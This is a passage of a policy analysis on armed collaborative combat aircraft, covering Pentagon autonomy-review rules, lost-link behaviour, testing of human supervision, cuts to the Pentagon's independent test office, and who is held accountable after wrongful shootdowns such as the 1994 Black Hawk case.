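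Many defensive weapons are exempt from the reviews. An operator-supervised weapon is exempt if it targets only equipment and protects a staffed base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft from "time-critical or saturation attacks". A similar exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles on operations. These weapons still go through ordinary testing and legal review.

### Where an armed CCA would fall

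The directive does not name CCA, so their category depends on what the Air Force intends them to do. The table gives the most likely reading of the text.

| What the CCA may do | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Fire only at targets that a pilot has selected | Semi-autonomous | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
| Select and attack drones raiding a staffed base, while a person can stop it | Operator-supervised | Probably not |
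| Do the same to protect a crewed tanker or another CCA | Operator-supervised | Probably not |
| Search for and attack enemy aircraft on its own | Autonomous | Yes |
| Keep selecting targets after losing its link | Autonomous, with no supervisor | Yes |
| Jam a missile without being told to | Autonomous, but non-lethal and non-kinetic | No |

Two of the exemption's terms could cause arguments. It covers "local defense", which fits a CCA circling the base better than one 150 kilometres forward, even if both protect the same people. It also covers only attacks on "materiel targets". A drone or missile clearly qualifies, but the directive doesn't specify how to treat a crewed bomber, which is equipment with people inside.

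Software updates could also change a CCA's category. A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs the reviews even if pilots rarely use the autonomous mode, unless an exemption applies. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, targets or missions take it beyond what officials approved. The Air Force plans to update and replace CCA software often, so someone has to check each version against the earlier approval. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether these checks are happening. When asked about the reviews, the Pentagon would not discuss any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

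The policy may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide. The law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days, so Congress may learn of one before the public does.

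The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that people can monitor and correct, but does not specify how the new directive should balance the two. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was long enough to analyse the risks, and asked how the update would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence policy bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

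Others want to change the definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and that the terms need an update. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose that the term also cover software that chooses targets and directs other weapons. This would close a gap for CCA. If ground software chose targets and sent them to a CCA without a person deciding, someone looking only at the aircraft might conclude that it was just following orders.

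### When the link is lost

A commander can't approve or veto anything without a working link. Bondar and Mande point out that most of today's uncrewed systems fall or drift off course when they lose the link. A CCA can keep flying, so its commander has to decide beforehand what it should do if that happens. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes weapons that use autonomy to finish an attack after losing contact from those that are autonomous throughout. The distinction is useful because finishing a task that a person has set is less risky than starting a new one.

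The CCA should often try to restore the link first. Suppose a CCA is 150 kilometres from a ground controller and descends to 300 metres to chase a cruise missile. It drops below the radio horizon, and the link fails without any jamming. Climbing to about 1,000 metres would restore it. The CCA can also try another radio or a relay, and a fighter crew nearby may be able to take command.

If none of this works, returning to base is the obvious choice, but it carries two risks. If every CCA went home as soon as it lost contact, an enemy could clear the patrol area with a jammer. The return flight is also dangerous, because a silent aircraft flying fast towards its own side's missile batteries looks much as the Tornado did in 2003. The air force therefore has to agree on a route, height and speed for returning CCA, and give these details to every battery along the way.

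On an air defence patrol, it is usually better for a CCA that has lost its link to keep searching until it reaches a set time or fuel level, then go home by the agreed route. It can record what it finds and send this when the link returns. While it keeps searching, an attacker can't easily tell whether it still has permission to fire.

Its weapons need a stricter rule. A CCA without a link should hold fire on any target that a person has not selected. If the pilot approved an attack before the link was lost, the CCA could finish it if it has tracked the same object continuously and is still within the time and area allowed. If it loses the object behind a hill and then finds something similar, it should hold fire, because the pilot's decision may not apply to the second object.

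Self-defence is the hardest case. A CCA should be free to turn away, release decoys and jam an incoming missile, because none of these is likely to kill anyone. Shooting back is riskier, because the attacker might be a friendly aircraft whose pilot has made a mistake. Suppose that firing would certainly save a $23 million CCA, but the attacker might be a friendly F-35 worth $110 million. Counting only money, the CCA should hold fire if the chance that the attacker is friendly is more than about 21%. Counting the pilot's life makes the acceptable chance far lower. Air forces buy CCA partly because they can afford to lose some, and they should accept that loss here rather than let a CCA shoot back without asking.

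However, an enemy who knew that CCA never shot back without a link could exploit the rule by jamming them and then destroying them one by one. An air force might therefore allow a CCA without a link to return fire in a forward area closed to all crewed friendly and civilian aircraft. Under the current directive, this would probably need senior review, because the exemption for defending uncrewed aircraft applies only while an operator can intervene.

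### Whether waiting for approval loses battles

Bondar and Mande argue that people cannot keep up with the amount of data or the pace of decisions in future combat. They want the United States to experiment with autonomy now, and warn that Russia is already learning from fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. But they also write that nobody has yet fielded a drone with true autonomy from start to finish, so it is unclear how far Russia has got. Their basic argument is still sound, because an air force that waits for a person to decide when its opponent does not may lose aircraft, bases and people.

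If 20 cruise missiles are on the way and a controller has 120 seconds to make decisions, taking 20 seconds for each, the controller could approve six shots. The other 14 missiles would get through that controller's part of the defence, even with interceptors ready to fire. Jamming would make this worse, because collaborative combat aircraft that had lost their links would hold fire on new targets.

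However, the same calculation shows that requiring approval does not weaken the defence against a lone cruise missile, and weakens it very little against 20 slow drones if a controller is available full-time. Dividing the work also helps, since five controllers, each busy 70% of the time, could approve all 20 shots at the cruise missiles. Filling the four extra posts around the clock would take 20 people and cost about $3 million a year, roughly the price of one interception with AMRAAMs. The five controllers would need a reliable way to divide the targets, and a larger attack would overwhelm them too. Still, before an air force stops requiring approval, it should find out whether its shots are limited by the approval process or by a shortage of missiles. Ukraine's F-16s, for example, are short of missiles.

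The directive also allows some risk. Under its definition, minimising failure does not mean avoiding all risk "by never engaging targets". A commander who holds fire to finish checking a missile, and so lets it hit a crowded base, has also made a serious mistake.

### Whether speed leaves any judgement

Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 had the opposite worry, that AI could choose targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A person with six seconds per target will mostly accept what the software proposes, so their approval means little. Faster software makes this worse because it lets the commander take on more targets in the same time.

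Defenders of autonomy can answer that a commander can exercise judgement in advance. One who spends ten minutes setting the area, time, target type and number of shots may think harder about the use of force than one who approves 20 targets in two minutes. Setting these limits beforehand fits the directive's broad idea of human judgement, and it is the only kind of judgement possible against the fastest threats.

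The Tornado shooting shows how a judgement made in advance can go wrong. People had plenty of time to think about the rules that classified the aircraft as a missile, but they wrote them for threats anywhere in the world, and nobody adjusted them for a night when friendly jets were flying home over the battery. Permission given in advance is therefore safest when it comes from someone who knows that day's air traffic, and when it expires before that knowledge is out of date. In the example of the box over the sea, 15 minutes is probably too long if friendly aircraft are returning nearby. The commander could give permission for three minutes at a time and check the traffic before renewing it. An aircraft would then have to start within 45 kilometres of the box to reach it before the next check, and one person can review an area that small.

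## Testing the aircraft and training the people who command them

A permission to fire that expires after three minutes protects people only if the CCA stops when the time is up and the commander remembers having given it. An air force can check whether the CCA stops by testing the aircraft alone, but checking whether the commander remembers requires testing a person and an aircraft together, which takes longer and is easier to skip when money is short.

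### From simulation to a jammed exercise

It makes sense to run the cheapest tests first, because a fault costs far less to fix before anyone has flown with it.

| Stage | What it can show about human command | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone, in simulation | Whether the CCA obeys its limits and orders to stop in thousands of situations | Whether anyone would notice if it didn't |
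| A pilot in a simulator | How quickly the pilot notices and corrects a fault | How the same pilot would do when tired, frightened or turning hard |
| Flight with a safety pilot | Whether the software behaves in the air as it did in simulation | Whether someone in another aircraft could catch a fault |
| Mixed formation | Whether orders arrive and the CCA keeps clear of crewed aircraft | How command works when the enemy does something unplanned |
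| Weapons release | Whether an approved shot happens and a cancelled one doesn't | Whether the person would choose the right target |
| Exercise with jamming and surprise | Whether command survives lost links, decoys and handovers | Rare faults, because there are few flights |

Simulation is the only stage with enough runs to find rare faults. If a CCA breaks no limits in n independent runs, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence, 300 clean runs only show that the rate is below about one in 100, and 3,000 show that it is below about one in 1,000. The Patriot shootings of 2003 happened about once in 20,000 flights, so ruling out that rate would take about 60,000 clean runs. The runs must also resemble the conditions the CCA will meet in service.

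Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen commands the US Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how to use CCA. In *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), the record of an Air & Space Forces Association (AFA) panel, Jensen hopes that crews will one day report a fault after a flight and get corrected software the next morning. Computers could test software that quickly, since fifty copies of a simulator could finish 3,000 ten-minute runs in ten hours. A pilot would need 500 hours to complete the same runs, so new software could easily reach a squadron before anyone has tested how people command it.

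### AI-flown fighters with a safety pilot

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force has modified so that experimental software can fly it. DARPA reported that AI flew it on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including dogfights in which it came within about 600 metres of a crewed F-16. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the campaign. Pilots on board the X-62A could switch the AI off, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights. More recently, the aircraft used its AI and an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet acting as the enemy, according to a headline listed with *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile And Did It From Its Weapons* (Rogoway, 2026).

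In Sweden, Saab and Helsing tested Helsing's Centaur software on a Gripen E fighter in three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025, also with a safety pilot. Centaur manoeuvred the jet in simulated combat beyond visual range and cued the pilot to fire. On the last flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D. Combat at that range is closer to a CCA's job than a dogfight is, because the commander of a CCA will seldom see the target either.

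Both campaigns are good evidence that AI can fly a fighter safely near another one, but much weaker evidence about supervision. A safety pilot feels the aircraft move, watches only that aircraft and has a switch within reach. The commander of a CCA 50 kilometres away sees it as a symbol on a screen and may have a second CCA to supervise. Test crews could measure the difference by introducing a harmless fault, such as a slow drift off course, and timing how long the safety pilot and someone supervising from another jet each take to respond.

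### Keeping drones clear of crewed aircraft

Air forces separate aircraft by giving each group its own block of airspace. Jensen told AFA that in a force of 150 aircraft, everyone flying near a CCA has to trust it to stay in its block, including on the way home. The unit treats the software like a student pilot, teaching it tactics only after it has shown that it can stay in its airspace and avoid other aircraft.

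A pilot commanding a CCA can't be the main protection against a collision. Suppose the CCA is in the middle of a block of airspace 1,000 metres deep and wrongly starts climbing at 50 metres a second. It leaves the block in ten seconds, but a pilot who takes eight seconds to notice and four to send an order needs twelve. The flight software, which the Air Force keeps separate from mission autonomy, should therefore keep the aircraft inside its block. Testers can check this by having the mission software send a command to leave the block and confirming that the flight software rejects it. The pilot still has to assign the right block, so tests should also cover a pilot assigning the wrong one.

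### Missile shots at digital targets

The two CCA missile shots of 2026 followed a cautious sequence of tests. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the YFQ-44A first carried inert weapons to check its handling. Testers then used simulation to check that it precisely carried out operators' commands to the weapon. The aircraft fired only after both checks. An Anduril executive told Breaking Defense (2026) that the company's software took in a target track, an operator gave the aircraft its task, and the strike took place beyond line of sight. Stassis reported on 1 December that the YFQ-42A followed in November with the first CCA shot from an internal weapons bay.

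The Air Force says the decision to release a weapon rests "exclusively with a human operator". In the same announcement, General Dale White said CCA can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both statements can be true if a person approves the target and the aircraft then carries out the firing sequence. In that case, the person may change their mind between approval and launch.

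In a useful next test, an operator would approve a digital target, learn during that interval that it was friendly, and order the CCA to stop. Repeating the test with later and later orders would show the last moment at which the CCA can still be stopped, which would probably come earlier over a relayed link. Approving a known digital target shows that the operator can authorise an attack, but an air defence commander must also be able to refuse or cancel one.

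### The Experimental Operations Unit

Normally an aircraft goes to engineers, then test pilots, and only later to the people who will use it in war. The Experimental Operations Unit works alongside the engineers from the start. Its first members were Jensen, whose background is in remotely piloted aircraft, and an F-35 pilot. In April 2026 the unit ran a series of daily YFQ-44A flights at Edwards Air Force Base. Its airmen checked the aircraft, loaded weapons, started the automatic taxi and take-off, gave it tasks in flight and handled the data afterwards, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril's YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators*. They took over all these jobs from Anduril's staff. The unit later flew the aircraft alongside crewed fighters at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, according to AIN's *U.S. Air Force Extends Collaborative Combat Aircraft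 Trials* (2026).

This is a sensible way to find out early what a CCA squadron needs, and it reveals problems that a manufacturer might not mention. Two months before the April flights, Jensen said the mental burden of managing other aircraft was "quite high" but expected it to fall as the software improved. No published figure shows whether it has. Jensen also wants CCA at Red Flag, a large air combat exercise, where other crews would not have planned their flying around the CCA.

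The unit has had trouble with debriefing. After a normal mission, a leader can ask a wingman why they turned left and keep asking until the cause is clear. After early CCA flights, software engineers searched through code for the answer, which was far too slow. Jensen would like to ask a large language model instead. This could save a lot of time, but a language model can give a convincing but wrong reason, so someone should check its answers against the recorded data. Otherwise pilots may learn to expect the wrong behavior from the aircraft.

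### Pass criteria for the person and the aircraft together

A successful flight is a poor test of human command, because the person may have had nothing to correct. A buyer needs tests in which the CCA sometimes does the wrong thing. An air force should adjust the suggested standards below to its own mission and settle them before testing starts.

| What to measure | How | Suggested standard |
|---|---|---|
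| Time to notice a wrong action | Plant a fault and time the pilot's first response | Nine responses in ten leave enough time to stop the CCA |
| Wrong actions stopped | Count planted faults that the pilot corrects before they do harm | All of 60 wrong attacks, and 90% of lesser faults |
| Correct actions stopped | Count needless interventions | No more than 5% |
| Recall of orders | Freeze the simulator, blank the screens and ask what each CCA was told to do | Every permission to fire, and 90% of other orders |
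| Handover | Ask the new commander the same questions | The same recall before giving a first order |
| The pilot's own flying | Compare flights with and without CCA | No extra breaches of height or airspace limits |

The third measure stops a pilot from passing by cancelling everything. Recall matters because a pilot who has forgotten what a CCA was told to do can't tell whether it is doing something wrong. Recall is also quick to test, and the test immediately shows when a pilot has mixed up two CCA.

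If pilots in a test stopped all 60 wrong attacks that the aircraft proposed, that would show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in 20. Wrong proposals must be rare in the test, because frequent ones would make pilots unusually alert. If one proposal in 20 is wrong, the test needs 1,200 proposals. At one every 90 seconds, that takes 30 hours, or three hours each for ten pilots, which would cost little compared with a single shootdown. The test would still not be enough to qualify each pilot individually, because each would see only six wrong proposals. A pilot who normally misses a third of them would have about a 9% chance of stopping all six.

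The results apply to the software version that the pilots used. The Air Force already pays its software suppliers to act on operators' feedback, and could tie part of that payment to these measures. A supplier would then earn less from an update that made the aircraft more capable but harder to supervise.

### Measuring trust

Officials on the AFA panel said that trust comes from seeing a CCA repeatedly do what it should. Colonel Helfrich said pilots at first wanted all the information and control over every detail. After watching the software work hundreds of times in simulation, they asked for less information and gave the software broader orders. This frees the pilots' attention, but it shows only that they trusted the software more. A few hundred clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of one in 100, and pilots who have asked for less information will be slower to spot a failure.

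Trust is useful when it matches how reliable the aircraft is. A tester can ask pilots before each task how likely the CCA is to do it correctly, then compare their answers with the results. If the CCA succeeds 90% of the time and pilots say 99%, they trust it too much. If they say 70%, they trust it too little and will waste attention on checking it. Pilots' behavior is better evidence of their trust than their answers, so the tester should also record how often they check each CCA and when they intervene.

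*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined trust in a light two-seat aeroplane that could fly itself, using about 200 hours of tests. Two test pilots and three engineers reviewed cockpit videos and flight data, then rated how far they had trusted the aircraft and how much trust each moment required. Take-off and landing required the most trust, and a pilot's hand hovered over the switch that would disengage the software during both. The hand moved away in cruise, where the software flew more smoothly and accurately than the pilot, and trust slowly rose.

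Some interventions had little to do with safety. A pilot sometimes taxied by hand because the software was too slow. Pilots also accepted rougher test manoeuvres when they flew by hand, although they knew the software had finer control. Testers should therefore ask why each takeover happened instead of counting every one as a sign of danger. The participants rated their trust long after the flights, and most of the researchers worked for the company developing the software, so keeping a hand on the switch is better evidence of how much the participants trusted the software than their ratings are.

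When a pilot commands several CCA, distrust of one could spread to the rest. In *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* (2023), Joseph Lyons and colleagues tested this with fighter pilots in a realistic simulator. The pilots trusted a drone less when it performed badly but largely kept their trust in the others.

If one CCA has a damaged sensor, the pilot should stop trusting only that aircraft and keep using the other three. That response is wrong for a software fault, because CCA that run the same software will probably share it. If one mistakes a returning friendly jet for a missile, the others may do so a minute later. Training should teach pilots to ask which kind of fault they are seeing, and testers could plant the same fault in every CCA, reveal it in one and see whether the pilot checks the rest.

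### What 45 minutes of practice changed

The Experimental Operations Unit was asked whether it needed a guidebook and training syllabus for the tablet that commands CCA. Jensen replied that nobody needs a manual for a smartphone, and that the tablet should be as easy to use. That is a good aim for the controls, but it doesn't help the operator judge what the drone proposes.

Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, tested that judgement with 40 French military aircrew, whose average age was about 24. Each flew a low-level route in virtual reality for 15 minutes. Every 90 seconds, a picture appeared in the cockpit with a statement about where a target lay relative to a reference point, as if a drone had proposed it. The participant had ten seconds to decide whether the statement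 was correct. Eighteen participants then practised on an ordinary computer for 45 minutes, judging 160 proposals and learning after each whether they were right, while the other 22 had no practice. All 40 flew again the next day.

| | Errors before | Errors after | Response time before | Response time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With practice | 48% | 25% | 7.5 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| Without practice | 51% | 43% | 7.9 seconds | 7.1 seconds |

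On the first flight, the aircrew did no better than guessing, which would have been wrong 50% of the time because half the statements were true. Practice halved their errors without making them slower, but they were still wrong about one proposal in four, which is far too often for anyone approving weapons.

Reported workload fell by about the same amount in both groups, probably because everyone was getting used to the simulator. A buyer relying on workload ratings would have concluded that the practice did nothing. Mistaking lower workload ratings for good performance is more dangerous, because crews may report that a task has become easier while still getting 43% of it wrong.

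The experiment has limits. The practice used the same task as the test, the second flight came only a day later, and judging positions in a picture is simpler than identifying an aircraft. But the training was cheap. Giving it to 100 pilots would take 75 hours and cost $9,000 at the Pentagon's hourly rate for an F-16C pilot, which is less than the cost of half an hour of flying in an F-35A. An air force short of money should look for more training like this before it cuts flying hours, and should repeat the test months later to see how much pilots remember.

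### The cut to the Pentagon's test office

Cost-cutting has also shrunk the office that checks weapons tests run by others. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge independently whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and said this would save more than $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The order also ended the office's contractor support.

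Accounts of the office's earlier size differ. Military Times counted 94 people, 82 of them civilians. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian positions, 106 of them filled. The unit breakdown in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The air warfare unit fell from 14 positions to four, then recovered to six.

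Hegseth argued that the office slowed the delivery of weapons and did redundant work that the law did not require. GAO agreed that the changes had streamlined some processes. Delays matter because aircraft still in testing are not available for defense. The services also keep their own testers, and the Experimental Operations Unit's approach resembles GAO's December 2025 recommendation to involve testers early, test repeatedly and collect users' feedback throughout.

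Critics fear losing an "honest broker", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. The experimental unit can't fill that role, because its job is to get CCA into service quickly. Staff at the test office told GAO that they now had more programmes, some outside their expertise. Breaking Defense noted a gap in electronic warfare expertise, which is needed to judge whether an exercise with jamming was realistic. The office also lost access to test data for about two months.

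It also oversees fewer weapons now. Its list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, though some of those removed had finished testing, merged or ended. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on a faster purchasing route in February 2026. GAO found a greater risk of undocumented faults but did not identify a faulty weapon that had reached troops because of the cut.

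The claimed saving of $300 million a year is hard to check. A former official told DefenseScoop that Hegseth's memo did not explain the figure, or why exactly 30 people should stay. Members of Congress were still asking for the analysis behind it in an August 2026 letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). If the figure is right, a year's saving would buy 13 CCA at $23 million each. One missed fault that led to a $600,000 repair on each of 500 CCA would wipe it out. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the Pentagon expects to spend more than $2.4 trillion on its costliest weapons. Ten years of the saving would be about an eighth of 1% of that.

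The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argues that faulty weapons will cost far more than the cut saves. This seems likely, although nobody can know how many faults the larger office would have caught. Restoring the eight lost air warfare positions at $250,000 each would cost about $2 million a year, less than a tenth of the price of one CCA. That is a small expense for an air force about to put new software in charge of hundreds of armed aircraft.

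The office had also removed all its public annual reports from its website by the end of July 2026, according to the letter, whose signatories say the law requires an unclassified version. Terrill (2026) reported the same removal in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. The removal also affects foreign buyers such as the Netherlands, which agreed in April to acquire prototype CCA, according to Air Combat Command. A foreign buyer's contract should include a right to the test results, including how many faults the testers planted, how many the pilots stopped and which version of the software the pilots were commanding.

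## Making someone answerable when an engagement goes wrong

After an accident, test results help to show who knew about a fault before it killed anyone. Suppose an American fighter pilot is commanding two CCA on a defensive patrol when a cruise missile raid begins. Within two minutes the software proposes 12 targets. The ninth is a chartered turboprop carrying nine people, which has a broken transponder and is flying around a storm. The display shows a 97% chance that it is hostile, based on three reports that all repeat one sensor reading. The pilot approves the target, and a CCA shoots it down, killing everyone aboard.

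Investigators find that other people had relevant information. Four minutes before the shot, an air traffic controller phoned the ground centre to say the turboprop had changed course, but staff logged the call in a system that does not send data to the CCA. Testers had noticed the double-counting fault before the aircraft entered service but called it rare, and the official who approved the weapon had read their report. The software's maker later found that the fault was common when several aircraft shared data. It warned the Air Force's programme office, which did not tell the squadrons.

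| Who | What they could have known | What they could have prevented | Likely consequence under present law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Little beyond the display | The shot, given time for a second look | Possible court-martial |
| Mission commander | That a civilian aircraft had changed course | The shot, by warning the pilot | Possible court-martial or loss of the post |
| Approving official | That the fault existed | Use of the weapon before a correction | A reprimand, or nothing |
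| Maker | How common the fault was | The fault itself | Probably none, because it gave a warning |
| State | All of this, if its offices had shared it | Any of these failures | Compensation, perhaps without admitting liability |

### The pilot and the mission commander

The pilot approved the target and is the easiest person to charge. A court-martial could consider dereliction of duty, or negligent homicide, which requires only that the pilot took less care than a reasonable person would have in the same circumstances, including the workload. A pilot who can spare 20% of their attention has 24 seconds for all 12 proposals, or two seconds each, but a sound decision takes about 20 seconds. Most careful pilots would probably have made the same mistake. The case would be stronger if the display had warned that all three reports came from one sensor and the pilot had ignored the warning.

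The mission commander had better information, and four minutes was long enough to pass it on. But if 40 messages reached the ground centre in that time, whoever read them had six seconds for each. It would be fairer to hold the mission commander responsible for decisions there was plenty of time to make before the raid, such as how many CCA to give the pilot and whether to connect the air traffic log to the patrol.

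### The official, the maker and the state

The official had months to decide, but depended on the testers' findings. If the official followed Directive 3000.09, there may be no offence to charge. Relatives would also struggle to sue, because American law shields the government from many claims over policy decisions and wartime combat.

Commanders have a similar problem when they accept a CCA for a mission. Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025), in *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, point out that commanders have no readiness report on the data that drives a CCA's behaviour. The Army still judged the readiness of its Patriot units by maintenance and equipment replacement, despite the friendly-fire shootings. The article proposes rating CCA data on seven criteria, including security, trustworthiness and how well the aircraft recognises deception. This is only a proposal,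 but a poor rating for shared tracks might have persuaded the mission commander to require a second sensor.

The maker knew more about the fault than anyone else did, but it knew nothing about the turboprop. In Boyle v. United Technologies, a 1988 case about a military helicopter crash, the US Supreme Court protected contractors from claims over a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The maker's warning to the programme office would therefore help its defence, even though no pilot ever received it.

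In 1988, USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Relatives of the people killed sued the US government and companies that helped build the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims against both in 1992, largely because the deaths arose from combat. An air force that wants makers to take faults seriously should therefore write contracts that penalize lapses such as failing to report a dangerous fault within a few days.

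The state is the easiest party to hold responsible under international law, because it answers for the conduct of its armed forces without anyone having to prove which individual was at fault. The state must still have breached an obligation, such as the duty to take feasible precautions before an attack. States may also pay without admitting legal liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims of the Vincennes shootdown. Such payments help families, but they do little to get faulty software corrected if the office that fielded it loses nothing.

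### Why command responsibility fits accidents poorly

Command responsibility makes superiors liable for some crimes they did not order. *The 90-Second War* and a follow-up article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, consider commanders' duties when AI recommends a target. The follow-up bases its proposed reviews on Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 86, superiors are responsible if they knew, or should have concluded from the information they had, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and did not take all feasible steps to prevent or punish it. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent breaches and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but accepts command responsibility as a principle of the law of war.

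This doctrine applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. The pilot believed the turboprop was an enemy missile, and such an honest mistake is usually not a war crime. The CCA can't be the guilty subordinate either, because software has no criminal intent and a commander can't punish it. The mission commander may have managed the patrol carelessly, but did not ignore signs that a pilot was about to murder civilians.

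A prosecutor might charge the mission commander directly with the crime of attacking civilians if the commander knew that CCA had already attacked two civilian aircraft and sent the CCA out again with the same software and limits. Some international courts have treated recklessness as enough for that crime. For most accidents, though, military offences such as dereliction fit better, because a prosecutor has to prove only that someone neglected a duty. That requires the air force to have written the duty down.

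### The responsibility gap

In the turboprop case, several people knew something about the fault. Blame is harder to assign when everybody took reasonable care and the software still did something nobody expected. In a 2004 article, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can know and control what it will do. A machine that learns can change its behaviour after its makers have finished it, and its operator may not be able to predict the result. Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for situations in which nobody can fairly be blamed.

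Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* in 2007. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. The programmers may have warned of the weapon's limits, and they cannot control its choices. The commander does not make those choices. The machine does, but punishing it would mean nothing because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon would be unethical.

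This argument is strongest for a weapon that keeps learning during a war. A CCA whose software stays fixed between tested updates is more predictable, though testers still can't foresee every situation. The official doesn't always have to predict each mistake to be held responsible. If tests suggest one wrong shootdown in every 20,000 flights and the air force plans 50,000, the official should expect two or three wrong shootdowns, without knowing which flights they will happen on, and is responsible for deciding whether the defence is worth that risk.

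Marcus Schulzke replied to Sparrow in 2013 that responsibility can be shared among the people who design, authorise and use a weapon. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that someone of high enough rank could accept responsibility in advance, even for actions they did not cause, which they compared to signing a blank cheque. Both ideas are useful, but shared responsibility can leave each person with too little of it to change their behaviour, and a senior officer who signs for a system they cannot change only takes on the blame. Accepting responsibility in advance means more if the officer can also refuse to let the aircraft fly.

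### The nearest human

In practice, the blame may fall on someone junior. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the person closest to an automated system takes the blame for its failures, even when that person had little control, and this protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots had only minutes to understand a confusing situation.

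The turboprop's pilot is in much the same position. The air force can truthfully say that a human approved the shot, but it gave the pilot two seconds to do so. Hayhurst and colleagues set out three conditions for meaningful control: the person must understand how the targeting system works, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice. The pilot may have met the first condition through training, but did not know about the diverted flight and had no time to question the display.

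An air force can assign responsibility more fairly by holding people answerable for decisions they have the time and power to make. The pilot would answer for ignoring a clear warning or breaking a limit. The mission commander would answer for the number of CCA, the civilian traffic information and the rate at which proposals reach the pilot. The approving official would answer for accepting a known error rate, and the maker for reporting faults promptly. If someone raised the pilot's limit from two CCA to four to save money, they would answer for leaving the pilot less time for each decision. A careless pilot would still be at fault, but the organisation could not treat an overloaded pilot as the only cause.

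### Eight minutes over northern Iraq

Keeping people in charge of every decision does not guarantee accountability. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The 19-person crew of an American radar aircraft was responsible for controlling the area.

The F-15 pilots reported radar contacts, but the controllers did not tell them about the Black Hawks, although the radar aircraft had tracked the helicopters earlier. The helicopters were using the wrong identification code for that area, and a second, encrypted check gave no lasting friendly reply. The lead pilot flew past and mistook them for Soviet-built Hinds, which Iraq used. The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks that changed their outline. The second pilot also flew past and did not correct the mistake. About eight minutes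 passed between the first radar contact and the shots.

The Air Force charged the second pilot with negligent homicide but dropped the case before trial. It gave the lead pilot immunity in return for testimony. It court-martialled only Captain Jim Wang, who had supervised the controllers on the radar aircraft, and the court acquitted him in 1995. The Air Force later barred several of those involved from flying duties for at least three years. The Pentagon paid $100,000 to the family of each foreign victim. The American service members' families could not successfully sue the government because the Supreme Court's 1950 Feres decision bars claims over service-related military deaths.

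In *Friendly Fire*, his book on the shootdown, Army officer Scott Snook found no single failure that explained it. Units had drifted away from written procedures in ways that suited their daily work, and nobody noticed how badly those habits worked together. The Army and Air Force crews had different understandings of who would be flying that morning.

This weakens the claim that autonomy makes accountability disappear. It also suggests that more time can help only so much, since eight minutes is 24 times the 20 seconds that the earlier calculations allowed for a sound decision. The pilots lacked the one fact that mattered, which other people had. Adding CCA to such a force would give investigators more software to examine without removing any of the human failures, so an air force should settle who passes friendly and civilian flight information to whom before it debates CCA.

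### The school in Minab

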